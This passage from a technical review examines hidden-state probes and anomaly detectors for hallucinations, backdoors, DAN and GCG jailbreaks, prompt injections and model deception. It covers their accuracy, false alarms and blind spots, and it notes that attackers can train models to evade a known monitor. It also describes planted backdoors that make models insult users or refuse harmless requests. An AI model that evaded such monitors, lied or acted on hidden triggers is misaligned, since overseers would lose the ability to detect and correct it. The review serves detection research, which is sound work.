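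Whitening multiplies each hidden state by C^(−1/2), which gives every direction a variance of 1. This transformation is reversible, so every linear probe on the original hidden states has an exact equivalent on the whitened ones. But whitening changes the effect of the penalty on large weights. Before whitening, a direction that barely varies needs a large weight to affect the score. After whitening, a smaller weight is enough, so the probe can use that direction more easily, even though most of what it contains may be noise. The fall to 0.790 reflects how hard the covariance is to estimate and doesn't show that covariance contains no information about truth.

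Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, found that regularisation matters just as much with more data. They trained linear probes on 15,090 responses to detect claims that a source document didn't support. With the default penalty, the probe on Qwen2.5 14B had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data and 0.801 on the test data. Restricting it to 512 principal components raised the test AUROC to 0.894, and tuning the penalty instead worked slightly better.

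A poorly regularised probe is therefore too weak a baseline. SIVR, for instance, beat SAPLMA by about four points, but on the paired texts SAPLMA scored 0.919, about three points below regularised logistic regression.

### Why the removal test had to reach chance

To remove the mean-difference direction δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, Lee, Seo and Lim subtracted each hidden state's component along it:

h′ = h − (h·δ/‖δ‖²)δ.

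This makes the difference between the two group means δ − δ = 0. A new logistic regression trained on h′ had an AUROC of 0.499. They conclude that the mean shift is necessary for detection.

A linear probe can distinguish two groups only if their means differ, whatever the groups are. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced a method for erasing a concept from hidden states, proves that the best linear predictor has the same average loss as the best constant predictor if and only if all the groups have the same mean. The proof covers every convex loss function, including the one that logistic regression minimises.

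A logistic regression probe is useless when both groups have the same mean hidden state. Its loss is a convex function of the score w·h + b, so by Jensen's inequality, the average loss within a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. If both groups have mean μ, both have the average score w·μ + b. The probe's total loss is then at least as large as it would be if every text received that one score. Zero weights give every text the same score, so they are optimal, and the resulting probe can't rank the texts.

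This argument does not involve the covariances. The removal test would give a chance-level result even for the coordinate that is ±1 for true answers and ±3 for false ones, although squaring that coordinate separates the answers perfectly. Lee, Seo and Lim also subtracted each group's own mean, which gave 0.503, but this control has the same flaw because it also makes the means equal.

Equal means prevent a linear probe from lowering its loss, but a linear score can still rank the texts better than chance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) draws this distinction. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 for true answers and, for false answers, is 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. Both means are 0, so logistic regression gives the coordinate no weight, yet ranking answers by it gives an AUROC of 0.9. This can't happen when both groups are symmetric about their shared mean.

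A useful version of the removal test would train a nonlinear classifier on h′. If that classifier also fell to chance, the result would be evidence that little signal remained in the spread. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that nonlinear classifiers may still recover a label after linear erasure. Lee, Seo and Lim ran nonlinear classifiers only on hidden states that still contained the mean shift.

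### What the other classifiers tested

The small neural network is better evidence for their view. It had 256 hidden units and could in principle have learned to use squares and products of coordinates, but its AUROC was within 0.002 of the linear probe's in all nine combinations.

This comparison is evidence against a large difference in variance along a direction that the network could find, but it could easily have missed a modest one. Suppose that, besides the probe's own axis, the hidden state has one independent Gaussian coordinate with equal means in the two groups. If its variance ratio were 7, combining it optimally with the probe's axis would raise the AUROC from 0.952 to about 0.97, so a network that learned to use the coordinate would have shown a clear gain. With a ratio of 1.73, the best combination would reach only about 0.954, a gain no larger than the differences observed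 in the comparison.

A network's failure to beat the linear probe is also weaker evidence that the probe already captures the signal when the network overfits, as some did here. Two small networks, SAPLMA and NODE-Probe, scored 0.919 and 0.890, both below the linear probe.

Lee, Seo and Lim describe twelve further alternatives. Eleven have results on the datasets they were trained on, with scores from 0.680 to 0.890. Most of them replace the hidden state with a smaller set of features, so their lower scores mainly reflect the information lost in the replacement.

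CovFisher sounds like the alternative most relevant to spread, but its classifier can use only differences in the mean. It subtracts one group's covariance from the other's, picks the 20 directions where the difference is greatest, and gives the hidden state's positions along those directions to a logistic regression. If the groups differed only in variance, CovFisher would find the right directions and still score 0.5. Its 0.834 therefore doesn't show how well squared positions would have worked.

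Three alternatives measure movement through the layers. One describes the curve formed by the hidden states' lengths and scored 0.773. Another uses changes in length and angle between adjacent layers and scored 0.798. The third measures the same kinds of changes over steps of one, two, four and eight layers and scored 0.840. Lengths and angles alone did about as well as the position along the mean-difference direction, but much worse than the full probe. All three alternatives are trained classifiers, and Lee, Seo and Lim didn't add these features to the probe to see whether the features caught errors the probe missed.

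The TruthfulQA comparison between methods that target the mean and methods that target variance also does not measure the value of a spread score, because the classifier used positions in both cases. Five directions chosen for their relation to the label gave an AUROC of 0.926, while the five directions of greatest overall variation gave 0.795. The gap depended on the number of directions, since using 100 directions of greatest variation raised the AUROC to 0.925.

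Finally, they compared the two groups' covariances. For each model on TruthfulQA, they listed the 20 largest variances of the true texts along their principal axes, did the same for the false texts, and found correlations of 0.964 to 0.982 between the lists. They conclude that the signal isn't a difference in covariance. But a correlation ignores scale. If false texts had seven times the variance of true ones in every direction, the correlation would still be 1. The comparison also ignores the directions of the axes, so two groups that vary most in different directions could have identical lists.

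### Sampling scores never saw the answers

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* seems to compare direction and spread directly. Aiersilan compressed three 7–8-billion-parameter models to 4 bits per weight and tested them on four datasets of 400 texts each. Linear probes had AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000. EigenScore, the log-determinant of hidden states over ten sampled answers, ranged from 0.433 to 0.529, and two measures of agreement among five samples reached at most 0.541. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the best probe beat the best sampling score by at least 0.367.

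However, the probes received the hidden states of answers that the benchmark supplied, whereas the sampling scores came from new answers that the model generated from the question alone. For a question about the capital of France, the dataset might contain both "Paris" and "Berlin". The model's samples have the same distribution in both cases, so any score computed from them has an expected AUROC of 0.5 on such pairs, even if it measures the model's uncertainty perfectly.

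Sampling scores therefore cannot distinguish between matched answers to the same question, and the gap of 0.367 is close to the probe's lead over chance. Aiersilan acknowledges the mismatch and expects sampling scores to perform better when models generate their own answers. The same mismatch probably explains the low score of 0.565 that Lee, Seo and Lim report for INSIDE.

Some of the probes' perfect scores are also partly due to repetition in the data. The simplest dataset has 400 items but draws on only 78 facts, with one true and one false text for each, so some of the test facts had almost certainly appeared in training.

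Neural networks with two hidden layers differed from the linear probes by at most 0.01 AUROC in every combination, which agrees with the paired-text study. But each test set had only 80 texts, so an AUROC near 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03, too large to reveal a small nonlinear gain.

Aiersilan computed the entropy of the last token's attention weights, an untrained measure of spread that did have access to the supplied answer. On questions that came with a passage containing the answer, the entropy in the first layer had an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. On the other three datasets, the best of three layers had an AUROC of 0.489 to 0.774. Little processing of meaning has happened by the first layer, so part of the high result could come from the length or wording of the false answers.

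Comparisons on models' own answers are fairer to sampling-based methods such as semantic entropy. In the OpenHalDet benchmark, classifiers trained on correctness labels still beat semantic entropy, but by much less than 0.367.

### From supplied texts to a model's own answers

Pairing a true and a false text from the same question or conversation prevents a probe from succeeding merely by recognising difficult topics. If the probe succeeds, the model represents the two texts differently, although the difference may partly lie in how the benchmark's writers worded them.

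But when a model processes someone else's false sentence, the falsehood doesn't come from the model's own failure to retrieve a fact. Even if confabulation makes hidden states scatter, processing a supplied text may never produce that scatter. The last-token design also gives only one hidden state per text, so it can't measure how much the states vary over an answer's tokens or across sampled answers.

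Rathmayr and colleagues tested a probe on responses from six language models, using the hidden states of a different model that only processed the finished response and its source document. Across four such observer models, the probe detected failures with an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894. Access to the source makes this task easier than judging facts from memory. Still, the result shows that a probe can detect failures accurately without using any trace of what happened inside the model that produced them.

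In a small pilot, Lee, Seo and Lim tested whether their results on paired texts carry over to generated answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 817 TruthfulQA questions, 447 of them correctly. Their probe scored 0.943 on paired texts from the same benchmark, but the mean-difference direction from those texts scored 0.477, about chance, on the model's own answers. For this reason, they explicitly limit their conclusions to paired texts.

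Probes trained on generated answers do work, but usually less well. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer 500 trivia questions and trained linear probes on the hidden states at the start of each answer. The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.583 to 0.726. In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability the model gave to its own answer was a better detector than the probe. For Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.671 for the probe and 0.752 for the output probability.

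Those probes had only about 400 training examples each, and the choice of token may also have limited their performance. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) found that information about correctness is concentrated in the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a linear probe scored 0.71 at the last generated token and 0.85 at the exact answer. The best measure based on output probabilities scored 0.75.

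There is also some evidence that nonlinear classifiers do better on generated answers. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, sampled trivia answers from three small models and appended the word "True" or "False" to each one. They then trained probes to predict whether the added word was right. A neural network beat LDA on every model:

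| Model | Neural network | LDA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 0.759 | 0.711 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.687 | 0.610 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.732 | 0.632 |

Poor covariance estimates can't explain this gap, because each model supplied at least 643,000 training examples and shrinkage left LDA's results almost unchanged. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a single direction misses part of the signal for correctness.

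The label's definition is a more likely explanation. Let c be +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let t be +1 for the word "True" and −1 for "False". The added word is right when c and t have the same sign, so the label is their product, ct. Both label groups contain equal numbers of correct and wrong answers and of each word, so c and t average zero in both.

If a hidden state stored c along one direction and t along another, the two groups would have the same mean, and a linear probe would fail for the reason given in *LEACE*. The groups would differ in covariance, because c and t always have the same sign in one group and opposite signs in the other. A network can detect this difference by multiplying c and t, so its lead over the linear probe doesn't show that correctness itself is stored nonlinearly. A direct test would train both the probe and the network to separate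 correct answers from wrong ones, with no added word.

### Do truth directions transfer between datasets?

An untrained spread score is more useful if probes need new labels for every kind of question. Lee, Seo and Lim compared the mean-difference directions from their three datasets using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosines ranged from 0.075 to 0.154. Two random directions in a space of this size would typically give about 0.013, so the datasets' directions are related, but only weakly.

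Retraining with 500 labelled texts from a new dataset gave Mistral-7B an average AUROC of 0.703, well below the 0.931 it reached when all the training and test texts came from that dataset.

They suggest that different kinds of hallucination have different directions. In support, they split TruthfulQA's questions into two groups by subject and found a cosine of about 0.85 between the two groups' directions. This evidence is inconclusive because the groups also share a format and a style of false answer, and directions that depended on format would be just as similar.

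Two probes can also give nearly identical scores even when the cosine between their weights is low. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the hidden states have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second. The cosine between the weights is −0.8, but the scores have a correlation of 0.998 because the second coordinate hardly varies.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore weight the cosine by the covariance of the test data,

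w_AᵀCw_B / √(w_AᵀCw_A · w_BᵀCw_B),

which is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores. In Llama-3.3-70B, this weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary one explained 56%. A cosine near 0.12 alone thus doesn't prove that two probes disagree, though the poor results after retraining suggest that the probes in the mean-shift study did.

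Tests on models' own answers also show limited transfer. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. They reported mostly scores above 0.5, but they counted a reversed ranking as a success, which an operator couldn't exploit without labels. Even with this lenient scoring, a transferred probe rarely beat a score computed from the output probabilities. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions or two tests of common sense.

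Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. Probes transferred among three sets of general factual questions but not to biology or mathematics. Training on six datasets and testing on the seventh didn't solve the problem. But a single probe trained on all seven did only slightly worse than separate probes for each dataset.

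Ying and colleagues report a similar result for supplied statements. Probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics worked across those categories but failed on certain kinds of lying. A probe trained on all the categories, including those kinds of lying, worked on all of them. A single direction can therefore suit many tasks even if training on one task doesn't produce it. This mainly helps operators who have labels from every task the monitor will face.

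How much performance drops on new data varies widely. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that classifiers using a selected set of neurons lose an average of 0.220 AUROC across subject areas, and some transfers fall below chance. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), however, a nonlinear probe transferred between school arithmetic and olympiad problems with little loss, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared skills.

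*TriLens* (2026) compares three kinds of trained classifier on the same four benchmarks. All three scored lower when the test benchmark differed from the training one. The score of SAPLMA, which uses a hidden state directly, fell from 0.778 to 0.678. That of ICR Probe, which tracks how hidden states change across layers, fell from 0.825 to 0.738. The TriLens classifier, which converts each layer's hidden state into next-token probabilities and uses their entropy, fell least, from 0.907 to 0.848.

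Tracking change across layers therefore did little to prevent a drop in performance on new data, while performance dropped less with measures of uncertainty in the model's predictions. The SIVR experiments had already given some evidence of this, since entropy may account for much of the performance that transferred.

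## Does spread detect backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections?

A linear probe needs labelled examples of the failure it should catch. An operator usually has none for a backdoor, because only the attacker knows the trigger. Anomaly detection needs only ordinary prompts, which the operator has plenty of. It records the hidden states that these prompts produce and raises an alarm when a new prompt's hidden states differ enough from them.

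The idea also applies beyond attacks. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) describes a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. Since the prediction looks the same either way, a monitor would have to detect that the model reached it in an unusual way. Researchers mostly test this approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, on backdoors, which they can plant themselves.

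The monitors in these tests catch many attacks, mainly by measuring how far a prompt's hidden states have moved from normal. There is much less evidence that attacks scatter the hidden states.

### Two uses of covariance

Suppose that two coordinates of the hidden state each have mean 0 and variance 1 on clean prompts, with a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. Two new prompts give the points (2, 2) and (2, −2). Both lie 2.83 from the centre in ordinary distance. The Mahalanobis distance for a point (x, y) is

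D = √((x² − 1.8xy + y²)/0.19),

which is 2.1 for (2, 2) and 8.9 for (2, −2). The point (2, −2) is far more suspicious because its coordinates have moved in opposite directions. A cheaper version, the diagonal Mahalanobis distance, divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation and ignores correlations. It gives both points 2.83.

This example uses covariance to measure how far one point is displaced. A change in covariance can also be the signal, when a group of values scatters more widely than usual around an unchanged centre.

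### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, use covariance as a yardstick twice. Their method, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), starts by passing 200 clean prompts through the model. It records the last token's hidden state at every layer, before the model writes anything. The difference between adjacent layers,

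δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ,

is the update that one layer adds. The path length through the layers would add up the sizes of these updates. LCF instead measures how much each update differs from the usual one:

sₗ = ‖(δₗ − μₗ)/σₗ‖.

μₗ and σₗ are the per-coordinate mean and standard deviation of the update over the clean prompts, so sₗ is a diagonal Mahalanobis distance. With 4,096 coordinates, a clean prompt typically scores about 64, because each squared term averages 1 and √4096 = 64. A shift of a given size raises the score most in coordinates that vary least on clean prompts.

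The scores vary in scale between layers, so LCF converts each one to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the clean average. A 32-layer model then gives a list z of 32 numbers. The final score is the full Mahalanobis distance of that list from its clean average z̄,

D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ Ĉ⁻¹ (z − z̄)),

where Ĉ is the covariance of the z-scores between layers. Two hundred prompts give a noisy estimate of this covariance, so Min and colleagues apply shrinkage. They set the alarm threshold at the level that 10% of the clean prompts exceed, leaving each prompt out of the covariance estimate when they score it.

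LCF counts as untrained here because it needs clean prompts but no examples of attacks. It adds less than 0.1% to the running time because the model computes the hidden states anyway. Min and colleagues compared 16 signals on Llama-3, including cosine similarity, hidden-state length and attention entropy, and found that the layer updates best distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones.

### Backdoors

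Min and colleagues fine-tuned four models to insult the user or refuse a harmless request whenever a trigger appeared. They paired each behavior with seven kinds of trigger, from a nonsense word to a change of writing style, to make 14 backdoors per model. The table shows the average share of triggered prompts that LCF missed and of clean prompts that it flagged.

| Model | Missed, all 14 backdoors | Missed, after exclusions | Clean prompts flagged |
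|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.4% | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 1.3% | 15.7% |

Min and colleagues exclude two backdoors, one on Llama-3, where LCF missed 77% of triggered prompts, and one on Qwen2.5-14B, where it missed 77.5%. Both backdoors made the model insult users, with a trigger drawn at random from several. They were excluded because the models also misbehaved on clean prompts, so the clean and triggered hidden states nearly overlapped.

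An operator would probably notice a model that insults users without a trigger, so the exclusion is reasonable for measuring how well LCF finds hidden backdoors. But LCF's output would not have shown that LCF was failing. LCF also missed 30% and 12% of triggered prompts for two of the remaining backdoors on Llama-3, and 10% for one on Qwen2.5-14B.

The strongest signal usually came from the later layers, but the exact layer varied. A version of LCF that used only the third-from-last layer missed 14.2% of triggered prompts on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.9% for the full method. On Gemma-2, the single-layer version did slightly better, missing 0.1% compared with 0.7% for the full method.

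### Jailbreaks and the comparison with LLMScan

For jailbreaks, Min and colleagues used the same four models without backdoors. "DAN" prompts tell the model to play an AI without restrictions, GCG prompts add a string of gibberish found by optimisation, and softer role-play prompts present the request as a creative exercise. As a control, they also tested the harmful requests on their own.

They compared LCF with *LLMScan* (Zhang, Goh and colleagues, 2024), a supervised method for detecting several kinds of misbehaviour. LLMScan replaces each token of the prompt in turn and measures how much the model's attention changes. It also skips each layer in turn and measures the change in the model's output. A small neural network then learns from labelled examples which patterns of change go with an attack. The table gives AUROCs on the same prompts.

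| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCF, DAN | 0.927 | 0.955 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| LCF, GCG | 0.864 | 0.912 | 0.976 | 0.972 |
| LCF, role-play | 0.896 | 0.968 | 0.923 | 0.979 |
| LCF, harmful request alone | 0.647 | 0.805 | 0.842 | 0.937 |
| LLMScan, lowest of the four | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.981 |

LLMScan's lead averages 0.16 on Llama-3 but only 0.03 on Qwen2.5-14B. LLMScan needs 65 to 113 passes through the model per prompt, which took 4.7 to 25 seconds, whereas LCF uses the one pass the model already makes. LLMScan also had labelled examples of each attack, and the test used new prompts of the same kind. The comparison therefore shows how much labels help against a known attack, but provides little evidence about attacks the operator has never seen.

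At its alarm threshold, LCF flagged 92% to 100% of DAN prompts, 65.5% to 99% of GCG prompts and 62% to 100% of role-play prompts. These rates count jailbreak attempts, whether or not the model would have complied. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) proposes tracking how predictive uncertainty changes over a prompt's tokens, but it also does not determine whether a jailbreak succeeds.

In the control on Qwen2.5-14B, LCF flagged 92% of the harmful requests that had no jailbreak framing, though a safety-trained model would presumably refuse most of them. LCF seems to detect prompts that are unlike its 200 clean examples, which were ordinary instructions. A harder test would include harmless role-play and gibberish, to measure how often LCF flags prompts that are strange but innocent.

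Spread is a small part of LLMScan's method. Because prompts differ in length, LLMScan summarises the effects of the tokens with five statistics, including their standard deviation and range. In Zhang and colleagues' original tests on backdoors triggered by a nonsense word, a detector that used only these five statistics scored 0.67 to 0.70, while one that used the effects of the layers scored 0.87 to 0.96.

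Zhang and colleagues also found that layer effects were more widely spread for jailbreaks than for refusals. Triggered backdoors had a narrow, centralised distribution, although its middle half was relatively wide. LLMScan can handle these differences because it trains a separate detector for each kind of misbehaviour, but a fixed rule that treats wide spread as a warning might not.

### Prompt injections

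Min and colleagues took 100 emails and 100 programming questions and made two altered copies of each. One copy contained an instruction to do an unrelated task, such as answering in a cipher, and the other contained malicious code. On all four models, LCF flagged every copy with an unrelated task and every email with malicious code. In programming questions, where code is normal, it flagged 43% of the copies with malicious code on Llama-3, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma-2 and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B.

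Length doesn't explain these results, since longer injections raised the score less than shorter ones did. The test is still fairly easy. In the examples that Min and colleagues print, the injected text is labelled as an instruction to the assistant, and the clean copy has no added text. But the label alone isn't enough to trigger an alarm. For one programming question, Llama-3's score was 4.24 for the clean version and 3.65 with labelled malicious code, both below the threshold of 5.57.

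LCF also needs clean examples from the setting where it is used. Min and colleagues had to calibrate it on emails and programming questions for this test, because calibration on the ordinary instructions they had used elsewhere didn't transfer.

### Why there were too many false alarms

The threshold should have flagged 10% of clean prompts, but on average it flagged 12.5% to 15.7% in the backdoor tests, 13% to 22% in the jailbreak tests and 13% to 19% in the injection tests. If only 1% of prompts are attacks, flagging 15% of clean prompts means about 15 false alarms for every attack.

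Min and colleagues attribute the excess to the small calibration set. *InstantForget* (2026), which also uses a Mahalanobis distance to detect backdoor triggers, gives a formula for how large such an excess can be. If an operator sets a threshold for a target rate q using n clean prompts that played no part in fitting the detector, then with probability at least 1 − δ

false-positive rate ≤ q + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

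For q = 10%, n = 200 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 19.6%. Lowering it to 11% would take about 18,400 prompts. The formula covers only clean prompts, so it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any attacks.

However, chance variation should sometimes push the rate below 10%, and all the averages are above 10%. This may be partly because LCF has no separate calibration prompts. Its leave-one-out step refits the covariance between layers, but not the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate, which are computed from all 200 calibration prompts. For Gaussian coordinates, this makes the squared distance sₗ² about 2% larger on average for a new prompt than for a calibration prompt. The difference is small, but it has the same sign in every layer. Setting the threshold on fresh clean prompts, as *InstantForget* does, would remove this difference.

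### Displacement and dispersion on TruthfulQA

Min and colleagues also tested whether LCF could detect false answers. They gave three models the 817 multiple-choice questions of TruthfulQA and calibrated LCF on other questions from the same benchmark, so that the prompts wouldn't look unusual just because of their format. The final score D had AUROCs of 0.475 to 0.580 and was slightly worse than chance on Gemma-2.

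They then looked for a difference in spread, which they call dispersion, and measured it in two ways. Variance across questions is how much the z-score at a given layer varies from question to question, and they compared this between the questions the model got wrong and those it got right. Variance across layers is how much the z-score for a single question varies from layer to layer. Given a single new prompt, a monitor could compute only the variance across layers.

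| Model | AUROC of D | Spread across layers, right answers | Spread across layers, wrong answers | p-value | Variance ratio across questions | Layers in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.567 | 0.666 | 0.754 | 0.0002 | 1.73 | 8 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.580 | 0.678 | 0.721 | 0.062 | 1.49 | 5 of 28 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.475 | 0.806 | 0.801 | 0.757 | 1.55 | 4 of 42 |

Min and colleagues discuss the ratio of 1.73 together with the p-value of 0.0002, but their tables list that p-value with the spread across layers, while the ratio describes variance across questions. The ratio is also an average over only the layers where a test found a significant difference, which leaves out 24 of the 32 layers on Llama-3. With this many questions, a layer with Gaussian scores needs a ratio of about 1.3 to pass such a test, so averaging only the layers that passed guarantees a fairly high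 figure.

The spread across layers was only 13% higher for wrong answers on Llama-3. The difference was borderline on Qwen2.5 and absent on Gemma-2. Min and colleagues don't give an AUROC, but we can estimate one roughly from the p-value. Llama-3 answered about 238 questions correctly and 579 wrongly. If the p-value comes from an ordinary comparison of two averages, the averages differ by about 0.29 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.58. The same calculation gives 0.54 for Qwen2.5. The low p-value on Llama-3 is mostly due to the large number of questions.

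Min and colleagues conclude that LCF detects displacement but not dispersion. They leave a dispersion-based detector to future work, so nobody has shown that one would do better here. But the formula for D makes it sensitive to some dispersion too. Suppose that two layers' z-scores normally rise and fall together. D is then large for a question that gives them opposite values, such as (2, −2). D also tends to be larger for a group that scatters widely around the usual centre. If wrong answers had much greater spread of either kind, D should have detected some of it, so its near-chance AUROCs suggest that the extra spread is small.

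As further support, Min and colleagues sorted the questions into quarters by D. From the lowest quarter to the highest, accuracy fell from 35.8% to 21.0% on Llama-3 and from 48.0% to 30.2% on Qwen2.5, but rose from 37.7% to 42.9% on Gemma-2. D is the displacement score whose AUROCs they had already reported, so this isn't separate evidence for dispersion.

They say the results are weak because hallucination shows up while the model writes, not while it processes the question. That claim is probably too strong, since Kossen and colleagues predicted disagreement among a model's answers from the last token of the question, with only a small loss of accuracy.

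### Quirky models

The triggers in these backdoor tests are relatively easy to notice because they change the wording of the prompt. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, studied a subtler change. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the "correct" names, and were then tested on hard questions with new names.

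The Mahalanobis distance from the normal hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. Llama's results varied widely by task. Its AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.94 on arithmetic tasks, averaged over layers. It was 0.504 on questions about city populations and 0.532 on judging the sentiment of a text, although Llama had learned the faulty rule on both. Mistral's AUROC on the population questions was 0.867.

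EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, also tried more elaborate features. Its *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that estimates of how much each part of the network contributed to the answer didn't consistently beat plain activations. Its *mad research update 2* calls the Llama results discouraging and says the group is giving the work lower priority.

How well detection worked depended largely on the distance between the two groups' average hidden states. Johnston and colleagues divided the square of this distance by the total variance of the hidden states. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. In these experiments, the Mahalanobis distance therefore worked mainly when the mean had shifted.

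A linear probe can easily detect some shifts that are too small for the Mahalanobis distance to detect reliably. Suppose that 4,096 independent coordinates each have variance 1, and that anomalous prompts shift one of them by 6.4. The squared shift is 41, and its ratio to the number of coordinates is 41/4,096 = 0.01. A probe trained on labelled examples would find that coordinate and separate the groups almost perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance adds up the squares of all 4,096 coordinates, and random variation in the other 4,095 hides most of the shift, so its AUROC is only 0.63. Real hidden states aren't this uniform, but the example shows how much worse detection can be when the direction of the shift is unknown.

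Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, found a similar contrast between triggers. On Gemma 2 2B, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.943 when the trigger was a fixed tag, but only 0.554 when it was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer. Their own method, which had an AUROC of 0.982 on the biographies, makes many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and checks whether the loss on a new prompt rises and falls together with the losses on trusted prompts. It uses covariation across copies of the model rather than across hidden states, and takes far more compute than one pass through the model.

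Researchers may also be able to find the right direction without labelled attacks. *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes directions from the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights, then measures the cosine similarity between these directions and the activations. After calibration on ordinary conversations, the method flagged 93% to 100% of backdoor uses, with a false positive rate below 1%. A baseline that used differences in the length of activations was inconsistent. The method requires the weights from before fine-tuning, and it was tested on different backdoors than LCF was.

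All these results assume that the attacker isn't trying to evade the monitor. An attacker who knows in advance which monitor will be used can train a model to evade it.

### Excess variance in a batch

Johnston and colleagues tested one score that uses covariance as the signal, which they call quantum entropy. It requires a batch of test prompts. They rescale the hidden states so that every direction has variance 1 on the trusted prompts, then look for directions in which the test batch has variance above 1. Each prompt's score combines its Mahalanobis distance with its position along the direction in which the batch varies most. The average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, better than the Mahalanobis distance alone on both.

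Excess variance in a batch doesn't mean that the anomalous prompts are scattered. If a share p of the batch has shifted by m along a direction with variance 1, the variance of the whole batch in that direction is

1 + p(1 − p)m².

When half the batch is anomalous and the shift is still 6.4, the variance is 11.2, even though each group still has variance 1. A large enough batch can therefore reveal the direction of a mean shift without any labels. This probably explains much of the improvement, since detection depended strongly on the distance between the groups' averages.

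The advantage shrinks when attacks are rare. If 1% of the batch is anomalous, the variance is 1.4. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* addresses this dilution by testing statistically whether a batch's hidden states differ from attack-free ones, and it looks for the features responsible. Its main result applies to the whole batch, so an operator would still have to work out which prompts were attacks.

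EleutherAI's *mad research update* describes one case that looks like real spread. The researchers estimated how much Mistral's answers to population questions would change if they replaced each attention head's output in the first layer with its average. Along the main axis of variation, these estimates varied far more for anomalous prompts than for normal ones, and the two groups didn't separate by position. Even so, a detector that compares each prompt with its nearest neighbours performed worse on these estimates than the researchers had expected.

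## Does spread help to detect deception and sabotage?

An anomaly detector can catch a strange prompt, but a model can also lie in reply to an ordinary one. To catch the lie, a monitor has to distinguish the hidden states behind a statement the model represents as false from those behind a sincere one. Most deception monitors look for the difference along a direction. A few recent ones also use the covariance of an answer's hidden states, and one detects sabotage very accurately. Its developers haven't tested how much of that accuracy comes from the covariance, and covariance can be informative even when the hidden states are no more spread out than usual.

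### Why a lie may not look like uncertainty

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and answers Canberra in all ten samples. The operator then instructs it to answer Sydney, and it does so in all ten samples. Semantic entropy is 0 both times, and the model may give both answers a high probability. The instruction is clear and the model has learned the correct answer, so its output may show no uncertainty when it lies.

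The spread of the hidden states could still be unusual, but it isn't clear whether it would be high or low. A lying model may represent the true answer alongside the false one, which might make its hidden states vary more. Or it might settle on the false answer from the start, and its hidden states might vary less than when it explains a fact it has learned. We would have to know which in advance to use an untrained score, because the score has to treat either high or low spread as the warning.

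A probe can also disagree with the model's output when the model isn't lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) sorted such disagreements into classes they call confabulation, deception and heterogeneity. In many cases, the probes were more accurate than the output because their probabilities were more realistic when the answer was uncertain.

### Linear deception probes

Most later work starts from the method that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained linear probes on two simple datasets, one contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other containing responses to short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings where Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct behaves deceptively.

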